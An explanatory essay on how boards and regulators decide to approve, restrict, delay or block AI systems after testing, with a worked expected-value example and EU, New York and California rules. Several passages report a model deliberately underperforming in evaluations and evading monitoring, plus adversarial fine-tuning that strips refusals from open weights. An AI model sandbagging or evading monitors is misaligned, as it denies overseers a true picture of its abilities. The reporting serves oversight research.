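# Board decisions after AI testing: approving, restricting, delaying or blocking a system

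## The decision a board faces after an AI system is tested

Companies and public bodies usually test an artificial intelligence (AI) system before they put it into use. The testers measure what the system can do, how it behaves and how well its protections hold, and they write up the results, often with a recommendation. Someone with authority then decides whether to approve the system in full, restrict it, delay it or veto it. These options are much the same for a language model that anyone can use through a website, a police force's crime prediction model and a hospital's diagnostic tool. A "board" here means any body with formal authority over that decision or a formal advisory role in it, whatever its name.

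### The four options

Full approval lets the makers release the system for every use and every user they proposed. The system may still have protections. For example, a company that proposes a chatbot with content filters and identity checks has full approval if the board takes nothing away from the proposal.

Restricted release includes a much wider range of options, because a board can combine several kinds of limits. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), an incident response framework for advanced models, sorts restrictions by user, volume, function and purpose. It covers limits imposed after release, but most of them also work beforehand. A limit on users bars known bad actors or, more strictly, admits only people on an approved list. A limit on volume caps the number of prompts, users or applications. A limit on function removes features, such as the option to fine-tune the model (retrain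 it for a particular task) or let it set its own sub-goals. A limit on purpose forbids certain uses without removing any functions. A board can also confine a release to one place or to a fixed period, such as a three-month pilot.

A company can enforce some of these limits by switching off a function in software. A ban on a purpose is harder to enforce, since the same function often serves both permitted and forbidden uses. *Structured access* (2022) gives the early example of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model. OpenAI treated keyword extraction as generally safe, disallowed spam, and judged social media posts case by case. Writing such posts takes much the same skill as writing spam, so the company has to know who its customers are and what they are doing.

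Boards can combine restrictions. For example, they might allow outside auditors, but not ordinary customers, to fine-tune a model. In September 2026, OpenAI said it planned to make its GPT-6 Astra model available soon but to open the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers first. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) adds less obvious settings that a developer can adjust in light of test results, including how closely the provider monitors outputs and whether the model deals with each user separately or sees many conversations at once and could plan across them. Most of these limits depend on the company running the model on its own computers, because it can no longer enforce them once outsiders have the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

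A board that delays a system refuses it for now and states what work or evidence would reopen the decision. Without that condition, the makers can't tell a delay from a rejection. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a pause during limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The company saw kinds of failure that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed, so it paused access and used the failures to build new evaluations. In September 2026 it also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

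A veto is a refusal that management cannot override, unlike even strongly worded advice against release. It is justified when testing finds a critical concern, meaning a problem so serious that no available restriction would make release acceptable. Whether a concern is critical therefore depends partly on which restrictions are available to the board. For example, releasing a model that can help design pathogens might be acceptable if only a short list of vaccine researchers can use it, but unacceptable if anyone can download it for free. OpenAI uses "Critical" differently, as a rating of capability. Its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra with that rating for cybersecurity, alongside stronger protections.

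### What the test report should contain

Developers of large models publish their test results in system cards or model reports. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 covers the usual range: general abilities, tests of safeguards, honesty, behavior when the model acts on its own, a long alignment assessment and evaluations for dangerous capabilities.

A capability evaluation measures what a system can do, including harmful things, when testers try to draw out its full ability, a process called elicitation. Many companies set a capability threshold in advance, a level of ability at which stronger protections become compulsory, and use the evaluation to judge whether the system has reached it. But Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, warn that capability results alone cannot measure risk and that developers have little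 guidance on how to include them in a wider risk estimate. For example, the results do not show marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing systems already make possible. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, applied the same reasoning to information in general. If instructions for a weapon are already easy to find, testers should compare what the model provides with what is already available.

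Alignment tests examine whether the system stays within its instructions and limits and is honest about what it does. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found that the model was flagged for serious misaligned behaviour roughly half as often as its predecessor. This comparison shows a board that the new model is better than the old one, but not whether either is good enough.

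The report should then cover the safeguards, which are measures that lower the chance or size of harm, such as refusal training, monitoring and identity checks. Testers attack these safeguards in a practice called red-teaming. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the make-up of the red team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can all change the result significantly. A board told that the safeguards held therefore needs to know who attacked them and for how long.

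Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, and it is the figure a board most needs. Developers often describe it in words, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 does when it calls the model's alignment risk "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. It is hard to hold a developer to such a phrase. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) proposes a firmer approach, in which developers simulate real use, state the rate of misbehaviour they expect, and later compare it with what users encounter. This works least well for models that use outside tools, because a faithful simulation may have to rebuild websites or files that keep changing. Some developers also present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

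The last item is the limits of the testing, which published reports tend to cover thinly. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 and found all of them weak on examples of test material and on the detailed conditions of elicitation. Without those details, a reader cannot tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can also differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats. A multiple-choice score is therefore poor evidence about a model that will work as an agent, taking many steps with tools.

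### Why a clean result is only a lower bound

If a system completes a dangerous task in testing, it has the ability to do so. If it fails, either it lacks the ability or the testers didn't find the way to bring it out. Testing therefore establishes a minimum for what the system can do, which can show that the system has crossed a capability threshold but not that it remains below one.

The gap between *m* and *c* can be very large. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from an older model, GPT-4 Turbo. The model at first exploited 5% of the cases in a test of buffer overflows, a common software flaw. Another team then gave it better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. Without any retraining, the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. *Frontier Lag*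 (2026) cites similar evidence from METR, an independent evaluator, which found that elicitation made much more difference than the model version on certain agentic tasks.

Testing can give somewhat more assurance about misuse by people than this suggests. The risk depends on what an attacker could get out of the system, so testers who are better than the attackers can offer real assurance. Testers may also have advantages that attackers lack, such as a copy of the model without safety training, though they lose this advantage if someone steals or publishes the weights. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testing could in principle provide this assurance, but think current evaluations fall well short of doing so.

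The argument is much less reassuring about harm that a system might cause on its own initiative, since the system might use abilities that testers missed or that it hid from them. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. The model did this on instruction, and it broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor in OpenAI's other alignment tests. Still, the finding makes a poor score less reliable evidence of a weak model. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

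A failed test can still be informative. A system that falls far short after skilled testers have worked on it for weeks is less worrying than one that narrowly misses after an afternoon, so a board can ask how far the system fell short and how much effort the testers made. It can also reverse the burden of proof. OpenAI did this in August, when it acted because it "cannot rule out" critical capability in a model still in preparation (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

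### Who decides, and whether the decision binds

A committee of company directors can bind management if the company's rules give it that power. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, and its chair has testified to two formal requests for delay, according to the advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026). The group found no public evidence that the committee's part-time members have dedicated staff. Directors don't run the tests, so they depend on management to tell them both what the testers found and what went wrong during testing.

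In many companies a management group makes the decision. Amazon's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), requires the evaluation team to report a crossed threshold to the senior vice-president for the model's development team, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leadership then reviews the safeguard tests as part of a "go/no-go decision". That decision binds the staff below, but the managers who made it can reverse it, so their refusal is not a veto. They rely on the evaluation team to be candid, and one recipient of its report runs the team that built the model. The assessment found no clear mention of anyone whose job is to advise and challenge management on risk.

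An outside advisory board can bind a company only if the company grants it that power. *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (Coulton, 2025) described OpenAI's planned Frontier Risk Council as an advisory group that would bring experienced cyber defenders into closer work with the company's teams. Advisers see what the company chooses to show them, and they may be able to repeat even less in public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an example, although METR is an evaluator and not a board. METR's staff saw the evidence and freely published their highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had taken place, so readers can at least see where evidence is missing.

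A public authority can bind the whole company, including its management and directors. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes approval regulation, under which a firm may not legally sell a product until a regulator has approved it, and proposes a version for advanced AI modelled on American aircraft certification. The regulator would set the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. Even this regulator would therefore rely heavily on evidence produced by the developer. It would also need staff who can read that evidence critically, and Anderljung and colleagues warn that a shortage of expertise leaves a regulator open to capture by the industry.

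### The 2023 proposal to match risk to release

It helps to settle in advance which findings lead to which decision, whoever makes the decision. Anderljung and colleagues made an early proposal of this kind for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In outline, a developer would release a model without restriction, release it with safeguards or not release it, depending on its assessed risk. Their fuller version has four levels, each with a hypothetical example.

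| Assessed risk to public safety | Example | Release |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk, even allowing for later improvements | A chatbot that handles elementary-school biology and some high-school questions | No added restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | An assistant that digests scientific literature as well as a person but has no new insights | Release with careful monitoring, for perhaps 12 months, and limits on passing weights to high-risk parties |
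| Some severe risks, some safe uses | An assistant that helps create vaccines but, without strong safeguards, could also predict which pathogens escape them | Guarded release: identity checks, forbidden applications, limits on fine-tuning, strict monitoring |
| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reduce with enough confidence | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture unaided | No release; protect the model from theft and consider deleting it |

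The second row is the most useful part of the scheme because it accounts for the lower-bound problem. Even if testers found nothing alarming in a model, it must spend time in monitored use, while people discover what it can do with new tools and techniques, before it can reach the top row. No leading model of 2026 seems likely to qualify for the top row at the outset.

The scheme also leaves much to judgement. The authors don't put a number on "sufficiently high confidence", and they note that the overall decision should weigh a system's benefits against its risks, which the table doesn't do. The table also has no row for delay. And because the scale covers only severe risks to public safety and global security, a welfare model that wrongly accuses people of fraud would pass at the top level, and any objections to it would have to be raised under other rules.

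### What remains unsettled

Three years later, Ziosi and colleagues reviewed the open problems in the field and found that developers still apply thresholds in different ways. Some stop a release when a model reaches a threshold, while others add stronger protections at each successive threshold. The same test result could therefore lead one company to block its model and another only to add safeguards. Developers also often leave out a safety margin to allow for weak elicitation, later improvements and safeguards that fail. In aviation, the regulator, not the manufacturer, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. For AI, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

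It is also unclear when the board should decide. Companies often use their most advanced systems internally before any customer sees them, and Ziosi and colleagues cite research suggesting that formal controls on internal use may be largely absent. Their review appeared in April 2026, and by September OpenAI had introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model before internal use. A board that meets only to approve public release may not consider a system until staff have been using it for months.

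Safety cases are also disputed. Governments, companies and researchers have recommended them as a basis for release decisions, but engineers developed them for mature technical systems with hazards they understood. The method is less useful when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. Even a well-argued case cannot exclude a danger that nobody thought of, and the review warns that it could create a false sense of safety.

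Company frameworks mostly judge each risk separately, but a board has to weigh the risks together and give one answer for the whole system. Help with a cyberattack, a slow loss of public trust and discrimination against a minority are hard to put on a single scale. In older fields, a new risk is sometimes accepted if the operator has reduced another by at least as much, but few researchers have examined whether such methods would work for frontier AI. Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether a single unacceptable risk should be enough to make the whole system unacceptable.

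## Weighing approval, restriction and delay

After reading the test report, a board still has to weigh the benefits of releasing the system against the risks. Even rough arithmetic helps the board work out how likely a serious flaw must be before a different option becomes the best one, and whether another test is worth the delay.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a full release brings 100 units of benefit over a year, and a restricted release brings 40 because it reaches fewer people. The system may also have a serious flaw that testers missed, which would cause 3,000 units of harm over the year under full release and 300 under restriction. A veto brings no benefit and no harm. Benefit and harm build up evenly, so three months of release brings a quarter of each.

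If *p* is the probability of a flaw, the expected value of each option (its average outcome, weighted by probability) is:

- Full release: 100 − 3,000*p*
- Restricted release: 40 − 300*p*
- Veto: 0

Full release brings 60 more benefit than restriction but does 2,700 more harm if the system is flawed, so it is better only while 2,700*p* is less than 60, where *p* is the probability of a flaw. Restriction is better than blocking the system while 300*p* is less than 40. The board should approve the system if *p* is below 2.2%, restrict it from 2.2% to 13.3%, and block it above that. Even when the system is 95% likely to be sound, full release is the worst choice, worth −50 compared with 25 for restriction and 0 for blocking.

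Restriction does well here because it removes 90% of the harm but only 60% of the benefit. If it removed 60% of both, it would never be the best option, and the board should approve below 3.3% and block above that. A board considering a restriction should therefore ask whether it cuts a larger share of the harm than of the benefit, which a cap on the number of users may not do.

### Whether to wait for another test

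Suppose the probability of a flaw is 5% and the board can order a three-month test. The test catches 80% of flaws but wrongly fails 10% of sound systems. Out of 1,000 such systems, 50 would have the flaw. The test would fail 40 of these and 95 of the 950 sound systems. It would pass the other 10 flawed systems and 855 sound ones.

Of the 865 systems that pass, 10 have the flaw, so a pass lowers the probability of the flaw to 1.2% and the board should approve the system. A fail raises the probability to 29.6%, since 40 of the 135 systems that fail have the flaw, and the board should block the system. Most systems that fail are sound, but the harm from the flawed ones is large enough to justify blocking them all.

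The system has an 86.5% chance of passing. If it passes, nine months of full release are worth about 49, so the whole plan is worth 42.4. The board can do better still by allowing a restricted release while the test runs.

| Plan, starting from a 5% probability of a flaw | Expected value over the year |
|---|---|
| Full release at once, with no further test | −50 |
| Restricted release all year, with no further test | 25 |
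| No release during the test, then follow the result | 42.4 |
| Restricted release during the test, then follow the result | 48.6 |

If the board releases nothing during the test, waiting is better than a year of restriction only when the test takes less than about 6.7 months. The board loses much less by waiting if it allows a restricted release in the meantime.

A weak test does not justify a delay. If the test catches only 30% of flaws, 35 flawed systems pass along with the 855 sound ones, so a pass leaves the probability of a flaw at 3.9% and the board should still restrict the system. A fail raises the probability to 13.6%, where blocking and restricting are worth almost the same. The board would have restricted the system without the test, so the delay gains nothing, and holding the system back completely during the test would lose three months of restricted release. With these numbers,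 a test has to catch about 61% of flaws before a pass can justify full release. A board should ask which result would change its decision before it orders a delay.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

No one has a large enough set of comparable AI systems to calculate how often they are flawed. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that there is little data from past incidents, so risk estimates rely mostly on modelling and expert judgement. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their systems can do and how people use them, and governments, which have intelligence on who might attack and with what resources.

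A board may therefore only be able to say that the probability is between 1% and 15%, a range that covers all three bands. It can still compare how badly each option could turn out. At 1%, restriction is worth 37 and full release 70, so restricting would give up 33. At 15%, restriction is worth −5 and full release −350. Restriction is never far from the best choice, which is a good reason to prefer it when the estimate is this vague. Climate and disaster planners use a more elaborate version of this reasoning, called Robust Decision Making, which tests each option against many possible futures. Ziosi and colleagues note that its suitability for frontier AI is largely untested. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis is a poor fit where uncertainty is high and many harms are hard to measure.

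Very large harms make the problem worse. If both harm figures in the example were ten times higher, the board could approve only below 0.2% and would have to block above 1.3%. A system that passed the 80% test, at 1.2%, would then qualify only for restriction. The decision would depend on differences of a fraction of a percentage point, and no one can estimate anywhere near that precisely.

Some regulators are also stricter about large accidents than expected value requires. The Dutch nuclear rule that Koessler and colleagues cite accepts an accident with ten times as many deaths only if it is a hundred times less likely. One reason to be this cautious about AI is that the industry may not get the chance to improve by learning from its accidents, as other industries have. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that irreversible or global harm would remove that chance.

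The arithmetic also depends on whose losses the board counts. Suppose the company would keep the whole benefit but bear only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers. For the company, full release is then the best option at any probability of harm up to 22%. At 5%, the company has an expected gain of 85 from release, while society as a whole has an expected loss of 50. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of competition between developers, treats harm to outsiders and the contest between firms as separate pressures to race. If that is right, a company with no rivals could still release too early.

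Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators used company revenue to estimate the benefits that justify a given risk. They doubt that this would work for AI, since revenue may not reflect benefits such as a fundamental scientific advance. They conclude that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies to set the acceptable level of risk.

### Releases that cannot be undone

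The worked example assumes that harm stops when the board withdraws the system. Under that assumption, even a full release during the three-month test is worth about 30, slightly more than a year of restriction, provided the board withdraws the system if it fails. If the board cannot withdraw it, the test result comes too late to help and the value falls back to −50.

On 11 July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release of a language model whose weights anyone would be able to download. The company had planned to release it the following week. This was the second postponement, according to BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*. Altman said OpenAI needed time for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas". He explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (Gizmodo, 2025). In his statement, he gave no new date and set no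 standard that the model had to meet.

A developer usually tests the version of a model it plans to release, but releasing the weights is permanent, and anyone who has them can retrain the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore retrained the model as a capable attacker might. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero. They then trained one version on biology tasks with a web browser and another on cybersecurity puzzles.

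Most results compared these versions with o3, an OpenAI model the company had already judged to be below "High", the level at which its rules require strong safeguards before release. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the rest. It performed about as well as o3 on tests by the biosecurity group SecureBio. It fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In cybersecurity, it scored below o3 and completed none of the simulated network attacks unless testers gave it hints.

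OpenAI also asked outside experts to criticise the method. They made 22 recommendations, and the company acted on 11, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). METR made 17 of them, but OpenAI had asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days (METR, 2025). METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

METR's main remaining concern was the threshold for rating a model "High". The earlier o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, so the fourth, on laboratory protocols, seemed especially important to that rating. METR asked for clear criteria. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it did not share them or its reasoning. Outsiders can therefore check how OpenAI ran the tests, but not how bad a result would have stopped the release.

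OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach "High" in biology or cybersecurity, even after the hostile retraining. Under the company's rules, the group advises and management makes the final decision, with a board committee overseeing the process. OpenAI released the model in two sizes on 5 August (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*).

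It isn't clear which of the tests the delay made possible. Still, about three weeks seems short compared with how long a mistake would have lasted, since users can now keep the model indefinitely. The tests were strong evidence of what attackers could do in 2025, because OpenAI's own specialists played the attacker with better tools than most attackers have. They are weaker evidence about later years. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used small training sets and simple supporting software, and people will keep finding better ways to use the same weights.

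### The argument that rivals already offer the same ability

Another reason OpenAI had for releasing the model was that other open models were already nearly as capable in biology, so publishing one more would add little risk. This argument about marginal risk can change a decision. Suppose that, in the worked example, two-thirds of the harm would happen anyway because a rival system makes it possible. Full release then adds only 1,000 of harm, and restricted release 100. At a 5% probability of a flaw, full release is now worth 50, more than the 35 for restriction.

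But if a rival really offers the same ability, users can also get much of the benefit from that rival. If two-thirds of the benefit would also happen anyway, the bands return to 2.2% and 13.3%. A board should be suspicious of a proposal that accounts for rivals only when estimating harm.

The argument is strongest for misuse, where an attacker can switch to another tool. It is much weaker for harm that a system causes directly. A faulty diagnostic tool endangers a hospital's patients just as much when another hospital uses an equally faulty one.

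Even for misuse, the answer depends on which models are used for comparison. At first OpenAI mainly compared its model with one rival, DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the retrained OpenAI model generally did better. During the work, two more open models came out, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and OpenAI found them competitive with its retrained model. The case for release became stronger within weeks because other companies had released competitive models, not because OpenAI's model had become safer. OpenAI had not retrained the rival models for harm, so the comparison probably understated what they could do. This supports OpenAI's case.

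If every developer reasons this way, the total risk can climb even though no single release appears to matter. Ten releases that each add 5% to the existing risk leave it 63% higher. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, and Wallace and colleagues themselves say that open releases should also face a test of absolute risk. Koessler and colleagues raise a related worry that a company that includes rivals' unreleased systems in its baseline can justify reckless behaviour by predicting that others will be reckless.

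A fixed baseline avoids some of this drift. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "High" biological capability by comparison with the tools available in 2021, so competitors' newer systems do not change the threshold. The framework still lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself judges the most important one, the effect on overall risk.

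### The cost of delay to defenders and patients

Delay can also hurt people. If a model can find software vulnerabilities, each month without it leaves defenders with vulnerabilities they might have fixed. If it can give good medical advice, patients go without that advice. The worked example includes these losses by counting each month of delay as a lost month of benefit. They can be large enough to change the decision. If the benefits were three times higher, full release would be worth 150 at a 5% probability of a flaw, against 105 for restriction.

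Even with the same tripled benefits, a better plan than immediate full release is to allow a restricted release during the three-month test and then choose the best option based on the result. This plan would be worth about 202. The board gives up some benefit during those three months but avoids most of the harm from a flawed system.

The argument also often supports restricted release better than full release. The case for giving a system to everyone weakens as it becomes clearer who would benefit. If a developer can identify the defenders who most need a cybersecurity model, it can give them access first, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with later models. Suppose this restriction preserved 80 of the 100 units of benefit. Full release would then be justified only if the probability of a flaw were below 0.7%, and restriction would be the best option from there up to 26.7%.

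Open weights are a partial exception. OpenAI argues in its model card that open models may be especially useful in global health, where privacy and cost can matter a great deal. A clinic that cannot send patient records to an outside company needs a model it can run itself, so a restricted online service would not help.

However, the evidence for this benefit was much thinner than the evidence about harm. The larger model nearly matched o3 on HealthBench, a test built from realistic health conversations. This shows that it can answer health questions well, but the test doesn't measure whether patients do better when clinics use it. OpenAI also says the models are not intended for diagnosis or treatment. A board that asks for worst-case tests of the harm should also ask who would use the system in the next few months and what they would use without it.

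### Whether a risk estimate should decide

Some industries turn estimates like these into rules by setting risk thresholds, which are limits, set in advance, on how likely a harm of a given severity may be. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between two such limits, a common rule requires the operator to keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the gain.

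Koessler and colleagues see advantages in risk thresholds for AI. A risk threshold refers directly to the harm that people care about, while a capability threshold only describes what a system can do. Risk thresholds also let a company compare dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons on the same scale. And because the company sets the limit before it sees the risk estimate, it has less room to decide afterwards that the risk was acceptable.

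The company can still adjust the estimate. In the worked example, a manager who wants full release only has to argue that the probability is 2% rather than 3%, and with so little data it would be hard to prove the manager wrong. Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in outside assessors, or splitting a risk into stages and having a different person estimate each one. An assessor who estimates only how much a model helps someone acquire a pathogen is less likely to know which answer would permit the release.

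They conclude that, for now, risk estimates should inform decisions but not determine them. Companies should mainly use risk thresholds to help set their capability thresholds, and then rely on the capability thresholds, because test results are much less uncertain than risk estimates. A high risk estimate can still have a fixed consequence, such as triggering further tests or obliging management to notify the board or a regulator, who might have the power to veto the release.

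This seems right given how poor the estimates are, but if an estimate only informs the decision, management can set it aside when it is inconvenient. OpenAI described its judgement of whether a model is "High" as "holistic", and because the thresholds were unpublished, METR could not tell how much weight the results carried. A board could reduce this problem by requiring management to write down its estimate before the tests and explain any decision that departs from it.

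The board also has to decide whether it would rather risk approving a dangerous system or restricting a safe one. Koessler and colleagues recommend a margin of safety that grows with the severity and permanence of the harm. In the worked example, if the board halved its limit for full release from 2.2% to 1.1%, it would restrict a system that had passed the 80% test instead of approving it, because the remaining probability is 1.2%. If the estimates were correct, this would reduce expected value by about 19 units over the year. That loss may be too large to justify for a system the board could withdraw at any time, but it could be well worth accepting for published weights.

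## What written rules treat as grounds for blocking a system

The European Union's rules for the most capable AI models include a margin of safety. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. By May 2026, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI had signed it and Meta had not (Christoph 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on "systemic risk", the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed this part would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

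### How the EU code decides whether a risk is acceptable

Before putting a model on the market, a developer must identify the systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether that risk is acceptable. The developer must explain in advance how it will decide, normally by setting tiers for each risk based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level.

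The developer then applies the safety margin, which has to allow for the possibility that the model will become more capable after the assessment, that the tests missed some of its ability, or that people will get around the safeguards. Suppose a tier begins when a model completes 60% of a set of dangerous tasks, and the new model completes 45%. If better elicitation has added 20 points to the scores of similar models, the developer should treat the new model as having reached the tier. The code does not specify the size of the margin, only that it should be "appropriate".

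A developer may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. This rule covers further development and use of the model as well as its release, so it also applies to models kept in-house. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the developer must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as necessary. It must also add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead. In practice, the rule therefore delays or restricts a model, and blocks it outright only if no safeguard can reduce the risk enough.

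Ziosi and colleagues left open whether one unacceptable risk should stop the whole system. Under the code it should, because the developer has to find each identified risk acceptable, as well as the overall risk. A model that is safe in every respect except that it helps with biological weapons should therefore fail.

The code's weakness is that the developer sets the tiers, chooses the margin and makes the decision. To compensate, the code requires the developer to send a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report must justify the finding that the risks are acceptable, describe how the developer reached its decision and name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, a kind of detail that published model reports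 often lack. But the report isn't due until the model goes on the market. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. The AI Office may therefore still be reading the developer's justification after customers have started using the model.

### What the Commission can do if it disagrees

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. Under the Commission's *Article 93*, it can also ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask a developer to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Requests to restrict or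 recall a model don't have to meet that test, but every request must be necessary and appropriate.

These measures are called requests in the law, but a developer that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The Commission's power is close to a veto because management cannot lawfully overrule it. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office can open a dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter.

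The Commission has so far acted by requesting information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). After incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details on how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

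In an open letter that Uuk describes, critics call on EU leaders to back every available step, up to removal from the market. They also note that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. Checking those declarations takes staff, and Christoph describes the unit responsible for the most capable models as small. A company's board shouldn't count on the AI Office to prevent a bad release decision, though the office can correct one.

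### New York's ban and what replaced it

New York came closer to an outright prohibition. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), usually called the RAISE Act, barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable ...". Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that, without meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

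The ban could have applied long before any public launch, because "deploy" included a company's own use of the model, apart from uses such as training and evaluation. The state's attorney general could also have asked a court for fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and for an injunction, so a judge could have stopped a release that the company's management had approved.

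The difficulty was that the bill did not define "unreasonable". When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had agreed changes with the legislature by then, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

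New York's amended law drops the ban and relies on transparency and reporting instead, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It also drops the requirement for a yearly independent audit and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. "Deploy" now covers only making a model available to others. Large developers must send the regulator summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

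The legislature removed the prohibition, although it could have answered Hochul's objection by defining an unreasonable risk more precisely. According to Cooley, the state will still require a large developer to pay a fee and file a disclosure statement, with details such as its addresses, owners and contacts, before it can build, release or run a frontier model there. The law therefore no longer sets a level of danger at which a model is blocked, though it can still block one whose developer hasn't filed the statement.

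The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) is stricter than many company rules about information that people can already get elsewhere. It excludes such information from catastrophic risk only if it is available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the broad class of AI model that includes large language models. A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a rival's chatbot, to show that its model adds little. This prevents the gradual rise in risk that occurs when every company measures itself against the others.

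### California's reliance on disclosure

New York took most of its new text from California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has applied since 1 January 2026. The California law doesn't forbid the release of a dangerous model either. A large developer has to publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risk. When it releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks, which New York's amended law does not.

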